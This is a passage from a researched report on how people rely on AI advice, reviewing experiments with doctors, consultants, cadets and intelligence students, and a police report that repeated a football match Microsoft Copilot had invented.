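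These results seem to contradict the studies in which models gave in. The kind of challenge may explain the difference. A user who insists that the Earth is flat gives the model a claim to agree with, whereas a consultant who asks for the reasoning behind a recommendation is requesting more arguments for it, and the model supplies them. None of these studies compared the two kinds of challenge directly, and differences between models could also explain the results. In either case, the analyst learns little from whether the model gives in, and more from looking for a new fact or calculation in the reply and checking it outside the conversation.

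### When the user doesn't know what matters

The clearest evidence that a good model and a willing user can fail together comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues in Nature Medicine, reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read a scenario about a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used one of three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

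When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at identifying conditions, with the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times higher.

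The transcripts show that information was lost both when participants described the scenario to the model and when they used its replies. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, depending on the model, although they nearly always did so when given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary details, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Many participants also saw a relevant condition in the conversation but left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were 39% correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

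The models made errors too. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. But some users steered a conversation away from a mistake, so people without medical training could catch errors at least occasionally.

When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users, the models did better than they had with real people, and the simulated results predicted the human ones poorly. This supports Laban's suspicion that his own simulated conversations understate the problem. Newer models may ask better questions and so lose less of the information users could provide, but the 2026 tests of gradual conversations give no reason to expect the loss to disappear.

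In these studies, the user needed some of the knowledge that the model was supposed to provide. A patient has to know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning, and a person asking about a runway has to know that the repair dates matter. To challenge an answer usefully, the user also needs a specific objection and some independent grounds for it, because a vague objection may make the model abandon a correct answer or produce more arguments for a wrong one.

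Analysts are least able to meet these demands at the start of a task, when their own understanding is still unclear. *Who's Sense is This?* (Cheng and Houben, 2026) argues that an AI system's interpretation could steer people most at that stage. Its example is a criminal investigation, in which a system might link clues by filling gaps in the evidence with assumptions, then present the result confidently in a diagram. The paper offers no data, but the risk is consistent with the early assumptions that Laban's team observed.

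Professional analysts should leave out less information than Bean's participants did, because they know their subject and have practice at weighing sources. This advantage is smaller when an agency moves them to an unfamiliar country in a crisis. An analyst new to the air force near the border might never mention the neighbouring base to the system. The system could then write a fluent assessment that omits the runway repairs and gives the analyst no reason to ask about them.

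## How often do people accept wrong advice from AI?

An analyst who sees nothing wrong with a fluent assessment will probably accept it, and expertise only partly protects against this. In one recent experiment, doctors who had answered a question correctly switched to an AI system's wrong answer about a third of the time. When the doctors were wrong and the system was right, they rejected its answer about as often.

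### Measuring reliance

Figures on how often people accept wrong AI advice come from studies in which a person answers a question, sees the advice and answers again. The first answer shows what the person would have said without help, so researchers can tell whether the advice changed it. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, researchers took this design from earlier work on how people use advice from one another.

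For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an aircraft is a bomber, there are four possible situations:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person is right at first | They agree | Accepting the advice is over-reliance |
| Person is wrong at first | Rejecting the advice is under-reliance | They agree |

Each mistake is possible in only one of the four, so each rate counts only those cases:

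Over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted / all cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong

Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / all cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right

How often people agree with the software doesn't show how often they accept its wrong advice or reject its correct advice. Suppose two analysts each classify 100 images with its help. Before seeing the advice, each analyst has the same correct answer as the software on 60 images and the same wrong answer on five. Only the software is right on another 20, and only the analyst is right on the remaining 15. The first analyst accepts the advice on all of the 20 and none of the 15, and gets 95 images right. The second accepts it on five of the 20 and all of the 15, and gets 65 right. Both agree with the software on 85 images, but their over-reliance rates, meaning the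 share of the 15 images on which they accept the wrong advice, are 0% and 100%.

Some researchers count how often people switch to the advice. This leaves out cases where they agreed from the start, but it mixes good switches with bad ones. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An analyst who counts 20 aircraft, sees the software's count of 30 and settles on 25 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

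These measures work less well for chatbots, because people often ask a chatbot before they have an answer of their own, and they may accept the facts in a chatbot's report but reject its conclusion. Several experiments therefore compare people who received bad advice with people who received good advice or none. This comparison measures the net harm from bad advice, but it doesn't identify which people changed their minds.

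### From cockpits to chatbots

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where automation had taken over much of a pilot's work but crashes continued. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). Two years later, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to flag and followed its wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted them. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka's team as arguing that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have.

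Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both complacency about automation and automation bias as problems of attention. People with several things to watch give less attention to whatever seems to be working.

This explanation fits the results of a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The review found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can therefore make fewer mistakes while its users catch a smaller share of them.

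### Cognitive surrender

Early automated aids gave an alarm, a reading or a label, while a chatbot can also argue for its answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond to a chatbot, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes a little thought. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

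In the first of three experiments, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles in a university laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to the others.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

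The 79.8% is not an over-reliance rate, because nobody recorded what these people would have answered without the advice. Many would have given the same wrong answer alone, since the chatbot offered the intuitive one. The drop in accuracy between groups, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is more informative. It means the wrong advice made at least three in ten otherwise correct answers wrong. That includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the rate among those who did was probably higher.

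### Consultants with a task the model got wrong

Professionals had shown a similar loss three years earlier in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The Boston Consulting Group study in which GPT-4 defended its recommendations drew on this larger experiment. The researchers designed the clothing-brand task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The right brand to invest in depended on details in interview notes, while the spreadsheet alone made a different brand look best.

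Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right recommendation, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to using it. By the same arithmetic as for the puzzles, at least 17% of the consultants who would have been right without GPT-4 got the answer wrong with it. In the group with the introduction, at least 29% did.

More than four in five unaided consultants reached the answer the researchers intended, which weakens Stephen Downes's objection that the task may have had no correct answer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might well notice the interview details. The consultants' behaviour is less likely to be out of date. They had all the files they needed to find the mistake, as an analyst with the runway documents would.

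### Doctors and faulty diagnoses

The one-in-three figures come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering, each doctor saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. The system ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, and its errors were its own mistakes, not ones planted by the researchers.

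| | Cases | Doctor made the mistake | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: doctor right, system wrong | 48 | 17 | 35% |
| Under-reliance: doctor wrong, system right | 171 | 61 | 36% |

The doctors still gained overall, because the system was right far more often than wrong when it disagreed with them. They were more likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong, when they thought at least one source supported it. When the advice was wrong, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases with apparent support and two of 25 without it. When the advice was correct, they accepted it in 93 of 121 cases with apparent support and 17 of 50 without it.

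Checking sources was reasonable, since the system was right more often when its sources supported its answer. The danger was that a source sometimes seemed to support a wrong answer. But the numbers are small, and the cause could partly run the other way, since doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

People with some training in AI still accept wrong advice from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they chose. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate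 errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors with the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, so if the three cases without errors were unaffected, the drop on the other three was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. The course didn't stop faulty recommendations from lowering scores, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had taken it.

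Explanations have not reliably protected people from wrong advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the recommendations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

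### Cadets, the public and unfamiliar aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, reports a 2022 experiment that comes closer to intelligence work. Nine thousand adults in nine countries (the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia) had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds for each image. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

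Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias. The bias levelled off among those who knew most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

In 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences in background, they found that the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 8.3% of the rounds in which they received it, compared with 18.2% for the survey group.

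Both figures are lower than the over-reliance rates would be, because they include rounds in which the person was wrong from the start. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If each group did as well as that in the rounds with wrong advice, the over-reliance rates would be about 11% for the cadets and 35% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. There are other possible reasons. The public's practice score was barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets had also volunteered from a single course, taken the survey three years later and come from a different mix of countries. The study is still encouraging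 because it shows that some groups can resist wrong advice fairly well, even after looking at an image for only a few seconds.

More worryingly, cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and in real life it would be, provided the testing was good. But in the experiment, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice independently of the label, so the label was no guide to accuracy. Analysts could likewise rely more on a system because their agency says it has been tested, even if the tests didn't cover their question.

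### What makes wrong advice easier to accept?

Expertise reduced the effect of wrong advice on radiologists but did not remove it. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists graded mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the percentages of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

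| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists looked almost equally capable when the suggestions were correct, and the difference in skill appeared only when the suggestions were wrong. A manager who saw only the results with correct suggestions could not tell which radiologists were able to catch an error.

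In several experiments, people with a favourable view of AI were at greater risk of being misled by it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from people or from AI, that was right only half the time. Among people who received the "AI" guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Among those who received "human" guidance, there was no such link with trust in other people. The experiment did not randomise attitudes, so it can't show that they caused the errors, and guidance that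 is wrong half the time is an extreme case.

Time pressure did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, which gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time under pressure and 74.6% without time pressure. But across all three experiments, people under pressure who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among pathology experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct assessment for wrong AI advice in about 7% of all AI-aided assessments, with or without time pressure, but their errors seemed to be larger when they were rushed.

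Rewards and feedback together helped people reject wrong advice. The third experiment in the series paid some of its 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback. Analysts have much more than 20 cents at stake, but they rarely learn immediately whether a judgement was correct, and may never learn.

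Financial stakes do not always make people careful with AI advice. In an experiment with real payments, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI system led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often cost them and other participants money.

Evidence on accountability is older and comes from simulated flights. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier study by the same group found that airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation were more likely to check it, though careful pilots may have felt more accountable in the first place. These results give some support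 to holding a named analyst responsible for a judgement, but they don't show whether this would work when checking a report takes hours instead of a glance at another instrument.

Wrong advice can also leave people too sure of themselves. Shaw and Nave's participants rated their confidence at 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence on each puzzle separately, and were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were less willing to admit ignorance after AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. An analyst affected in this way might give a minister a weak judgement with high confidence.

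### When people reject correct advice

Rejecting correct advice can be just as harmful as over-reliance, though it receives less attention. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

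The best direct measurement is from Chanda and colleagues. Doctors in their study rejected correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have corrected their mistake, and accepted wrong advice in 17 cases. The two rates were almost equal, but rejections of correct advice were more common because the system was usually right. An organisation that tried only to stop doctors accepting wrong advice would have left most of the avoidable errors in place.

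*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, also seems to show under-reliance. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Doctors may have seen good answers and rejected them, or they may have failed to obtain those answers, as Bean's participants often did when they described symptoms incompletely. The trial did not record the doctors' answers before they used the model, so its scores can't separate these two explanations.

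People can also rely too little on AI by rarely or never asking it. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all. With no time limit, they solved about half the puzzles, while regular users solved 80% of those on which the chatbot was right and only 20% of those on which it was wrong. Avoiding the chatbot was therefore a sensible choice for anyone who suspected how unreliable it was.

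The West Point study reports that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance. That figure is doubtful because it seems to count people who were already right and kept their answer as having rejected the advice. The totals behind it, 516 and 1,592 rounds, are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, not just those in which the advice contradicted the person. The study's results on wrong advice are sound, but it gives no usable under-reliance rate.

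### Is it rational to defer?

Following a system that is usually more accurate than the analyst looks more like good sense than bias. In the example of the 100 images, the software is right on 80 and each analyst on 75. An analyst who always accepts the advice has an over-reliance rate of 100% but gets 80 right, five more than by working alone. When the two disagree, the software is right 20 times out of 35, so without any other information the analyst should accept its answer.

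Shaw and Nave's results partly support this objection. Their chatbot was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone, who were right 45.8% of the time. The group with access to it averaged about 51% correct over all the puzzles. Following the chatbot did not lower people's accuracy overall, even though they accepted most of its errors.

But the analysts in the example could get 95 images right by accepting the advice only when it is correct. Always deferring makes sense only if they cannot tell when it is wrong, or if checking would take too much effort. In several of the experiments, people could have found out whether the advice was correct. It takes a few seconds to see that a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together. Cadets could compare the picture with the guide, and most consultants without GPT-4 found the answer in the files. Klingbeil's participants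 went against information they already had, so it is hard to argue that they were sensibly saving effort.

Analysts who accept every AI assessment also defeat the purpose of review, which is to catch the cases where the system is wrong. If a hostile government discovers what sort of evidence misleads the system, a good average record will offer little protection against deliberate deception.

People with a high over-reliance rate may be behaving rationally, but their review is not catching errors, and an agency that counts on that review needs to know this.

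### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

Many of these experiments used far more errors than a good system would make. The trial in Pakistan had errors in three of six cases. In Dratsch's study, the AI's suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, after ten correct suggestions meant to win the radiologists' trust. Researchers may also write errors that are unusually persuasive or easy to spot. These figures therefore don't estimate how often AI harms decisions in ordinary use.

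Studies of errors that the systems made themselves are a useful check:

| Who received the advice | Origin of the errors | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology doctors (Chanda and colleagues) | The system's own | Right answers dropped for wrong advice | 35% |
| Clinicians reading heart traces (*Black Box Warning*) | The software's own | Wrong diagnoses accepted | About 25% |
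| Cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Planted | Switches to wrong advice, per round with wrong advice | 8.3% |
| Young public (Kahn and colleagues) | Planted | The same | 18.2% |
| Laboratory participants with puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | Planted | Wrong answers followed, when people asked | 79.8% |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. People also accept wrong advice when researchers haven't planted the errors. In the heart-trace study, 10% of patients received unnecessary drugs after the software wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat.

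When a system is rarely wrong, the total harm from accepting its wrong advice can be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers found harm from adopting the wrong prediction in 12 of those 120, or 0.2% of all observations.

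Another trial found no sign of copying in everyday practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before seeing them with notes from ordinary consultations. A computer classifier could tell them apart barely better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment, because the trial did not compare right and wrong advice.

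There is still little evidence from real workplaces. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that the known cases of harm are often isolated, and attributes this partly to a lack of good ways to measure over-reliance on chatbots. In their international assessment, Bengio and colleagues treat automation bias as a risk to human autonomy and say the evidence that AI tools encourage it is early. Laboratory evidence that people accept wrong advice is much stronger than the evidence of harm in practice.

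Experiments with frequent errors may also understate the problem, because people who see a system fail repeatedly have reason to become suspicious. Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate automation supports this. However, high error rates also occur outside experiments. The lung software was wrong about 2% of the time on a narrow task, but even the best models still fail to complete most of the tasks on Mercor's legal test. An analyst who uses AI for a long assessment may encounter errors about as often as the doctors in Pakistan did, and those errors will be harder to find than a wrong diagnosis in a one-page case.

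## What happens when intelligence analysts use AI?

Researchers have published few studies of AI with people who do intelligence work, and most of those studies used tools that are now old. In the experiment closest to real intelligence work, soldiers studying intelligence answered questions about a chemical attack better with an AI tool than without one, mainly when the questions had short factual answers. The best-documented case outside the laboratory is from October 2025, when a British police force gave a safety committee a report that mentioned a football match Microsoft Copilot had made up.

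### A gas attack, 50 articles and 30 minutes

On 4 April 2017 sarin gas killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria where the government's opponents were strong. The American, British, French and German governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel gas store with conventional bombs. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) turned this dispute into a timed exercise.

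Thirty soldiers, aged 20 to 33, on a master's course in intelligence and security studies received 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and a third had nothing to do with it. All of them contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a search for those words could not separate the three groups. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer a military leader's questions in a few key points, citing at least one article for each answer. They then had five minutes to rate how likely various statements were to be true and how confident they felt in their ratings.

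The researchers randomly assigned the soldiers to use a tool called deepCOM with or without its AI functions. The AI version answered whole questions and cited the articles it used, shortened articles to between a third and a half of their length, and labelled the names of people, places and organisations. The other version offered a keyword search and showed the opening words of each paragraph. The researchers excluded one person for technical reasons, leaving 14 soldiers with the AI functions and 15 without.

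Seven experienced military analysts supplied the answer key by doing the same task without AI or a time limit. They took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

### Better answers, mostly to factual questions

Soldiers with the AI functions scored over six and a half points more on average. The 21 questions were worth one to three points each, so the gap was at least a tenth of the available points. The AI group did better on 20 of the questions.

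The difference was statistically significant for four of the seven groups of questions. The questions in those four groups mostly had short factual answers, such as "insurgents", "between 100 and 400" or "cruise missiles". The other three groups needed longer answers that made an argument. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the AI functions help less as information becomes more complex and ambiguous.

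That is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers sorted the questions by complexity after they knew which differences were significant. Two of the three groups of questions without a clear benefit came near the end, when soldiers in both conditions were running out of time. With only 29 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

The answer key came from seven experienced analysts and could be wrong on some questions. They are unlikely to be mistaken about which weapon the US fired, but they had all read the same 50 articles, and that reporting could have misled them all about who released the gas. A high score on that kind of question shows only that a soldier agreed with the analysts.

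Speed probably explains much of the benefit. The soldiers without AI got through fewer articles, and with three or four hours they might have caught up. An analyst in a crisis doesn't have that long, so finding facts faster is valuable in itself. But the study doesn't show that the tool improved anyone's judgement once they had the facts.

Nitzl and colleagues also suggest that AI saves time, though their comparison doesn't support this. The experts took nearly four hours and the soldiers who had AI took half an hour, but a timer stopped the soldiers at that point whether or not they had finished, and their answers were less complete than the experts'. The soldiers thought the AI functions could speed up analysis, rating this 3.9 out of 5 on average.

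### Likelihood and confidence

The soldiers with AI also gave likelihood ratings closer to the experts'. One statement was that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Almost all the experts considered this highly unlikely, as did most of the AI group, while the control group on average rated it merely unlikely. When the statements were grouped by topic, however, the difference was significant for only two groups.

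Having AI made no significant difference to participants' confidence. On a three-point scale, the soldiers averaged 2.02 and the experts 2.38. Nitzl and colleagues think the soldiers were less confident because they knew they had not had time to read everything.

This is mildly encouraging. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, whereas these soldiers did better with AI without becoming noticeably more confident. Their caution was reasonable, given how much they had left unread. But the study was small and could easily have missed a modest rise in confidence. The soldiers also had to cite articles, which may have reminded them how much they hadn't read.

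### Questions with no answer in the files

The correct answer to two trick questions was "none": which other nations took part in the American strike that followed the gas attack, and what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The AI search got both wrong. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always found some passage that could answer the question.

The guessing problem matters a great deal to analysts because the absence of a report can be evidence. Suppose that no report says munitions have left storage near the border, which is evidence against an attack. A search that returned a passage about an old munitions transfer could lead an analyst to see evidence for an attack instead. The passage would be real and the citation would work, so the analyst would have to read the passage closely to notice that it didn't answer the question.

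The experiment can't show how often the soldiers accepted such answers. Nobody recorded the soldiers' own answers before they saw the tool's, so there is no over-reliance rate to compare with those for doctors or the West Point cadets.

Some of the tool's other errors were easier to notice. The labelling function sometimes marked people as places, and three soldiers who had meant to use it to find relevant articles stopped using it because of problems like this. They preferred the summaries, which they rated 4.2 out of 5 for use in military analysis, compared with 3.4 for the AI search.

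Summaries can contain errors that are harder to see. In tests with other settings, the model added too much information from its training that was not in the article. An analyst reading such a summary could not tell what the source had reported from what the model had learned elsewhere. The version the soldiers used avoided most of this by cutting parts of sentences instead of rewriting them.

The paper was submitted to the journal in December 2024, so the tool predates current models and agents. An agent that can work through hundreds of files in one task would probably find more in half an hour than these soldiers did. One of the paper's four authors worked at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, so the favourable results call for some caution, though the paper also reports the tool's mistakes.

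### What professionals report and what they do

An agency that asks its analysts how much they rely on AI may not get accurate answers. In *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023), Stephen Hood of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for satellite imagery and maps, describes two sets of experiments he ran on how people use an AI system's recommendations. In one, experienced professionals reported relying more on the system when its recommendations came with more explanation, but their decisions showed no such increase.

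The professionals were, however, more accurate with the fuller explanations. If their accuracy rose but their reliance did not, they may have become better at choosing which recommendations to accept, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

A second experiment let professionals choose how much explanation to see. This also made them more accurate, whichever level they chose, and they disliked the system less. Because the level did not matter, the content of the explanations cannot be the only reason they improved. Hood found that people were also more engaged in the task when they had a choice, and the extra attention may have helped them as much as the explanations did.

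The other set of experiments compared self-described experts on the subject with self-described non-experts. The non-experts were more likely to accept recommendations when the system presented them in a different format each time, and a survey afterwards suggested that they had done so deliberately. Changing the format doesn't make a recommendation any more likely to be right, so the result is worrying for an agency whose analysts switch between several tools. Hood recommends standard displays.

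People who considered themselves experts, by contrast, engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms, even when the extra explanation improved their own accuracy. Within one agency, analysts who are new to a subject could therefore over-rely on algorithms while those who know it best are averse to them, and an office-wide average would hide both problems.

Hood did this work during a fellowship in 2020–21, before ChatGPT existed. The recommendations were much simpler than the written arguments a chatbot gives for its conclusions, so the results are better evidence about people than about today's tools.

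Two other studies asked professionals about their experience. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022), Dorton and Harper collected incidents in which intelligence professionals had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. The most common factors were the tool's performance and whether people could understand how it reached its output. Toniolo and colleagues (2023) had experts evaluate CISpaces, a tool that helps analysts lay out competing hypotheses and the evidence for each. Both studies concern tools older than current language models. Accounts of past incidents can help explain why analysts abandon a tool, but people can misremember, and Hood's results show that analysts' trust in a tool may not match their decisions.

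### A match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council's safety advisory group had to recommend conditions for the match, and West Midlands Police told it what risks to expect. As is typical in analytic work, the officers had incomplete and conflicting reports about who might cause trouble and little time to check them.

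In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate, reconstructed what happened from about 200 documents and 20 interviews. He set out his preliminary findings in a letter to the home secretary on 14 January 2026. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of parliament, added details in February.

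The police first planned to let Maccabi fans attend. They changed their minds after meeting online with Dutch officers on 1 October and reviewing official Dutch reports. The officers had dealt with serious disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. On 7 October the police briefed the safety group in person. Cooke found no material error in the main briefing, though another officer gave a wrong figure for the number of Palestinian flags burned in Amsterdam.

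Two days later, the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding away fans. The gold commander, the officer in charge of strategy, replied on 10 October with a letter that contained false statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October, after another briefing, the group decided that Maccabi fans should get no tickets.

The prime minister called this "the wrong decision", and it drew wide public criticism. The group's chair then asked the police to put their evidence in writing for a meeting on 24 October to reconsider the matter. The silver commander, who planned the operation, wrote the report, and the force's most senior leaders approved it. The report said Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, and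 called it "an AI hallucination".

### Did the invented match cause the ban?

The invented match appeared in a report written after the group had voted to exclude the fans, so it cannot have caused that decision. Some accounts are unclear about this. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* described the error in its headline as "behind" the ban. The IOPC (2026), the watchdog that investigates police conduct, stated in August that the report of 24 October "underpinned the decision". That fits the inspectorate's dates only if "the decision" includes the group's later reconsideration of the ban.

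AI may have had an earlier influence, though. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October also came from an AI search. The group's chair therefore had AI-generated claims six days before the ban. The police did not repeat the letter's errors at the meeting on 16 October, but Cooke thinks the commanders would have had them in mind when making their recommendation.

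The police already wanted to exclude away fans by 9 October, when the chair asked them to explain why, so the later letter can't have created that preference. It may have helped to persuade a group that wanted better reasons, but nobody can say with confidence what the group would have decided without it.

### One AI error among many

The match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report of 24 October:

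| What the police reported | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 for a different match in Paris |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
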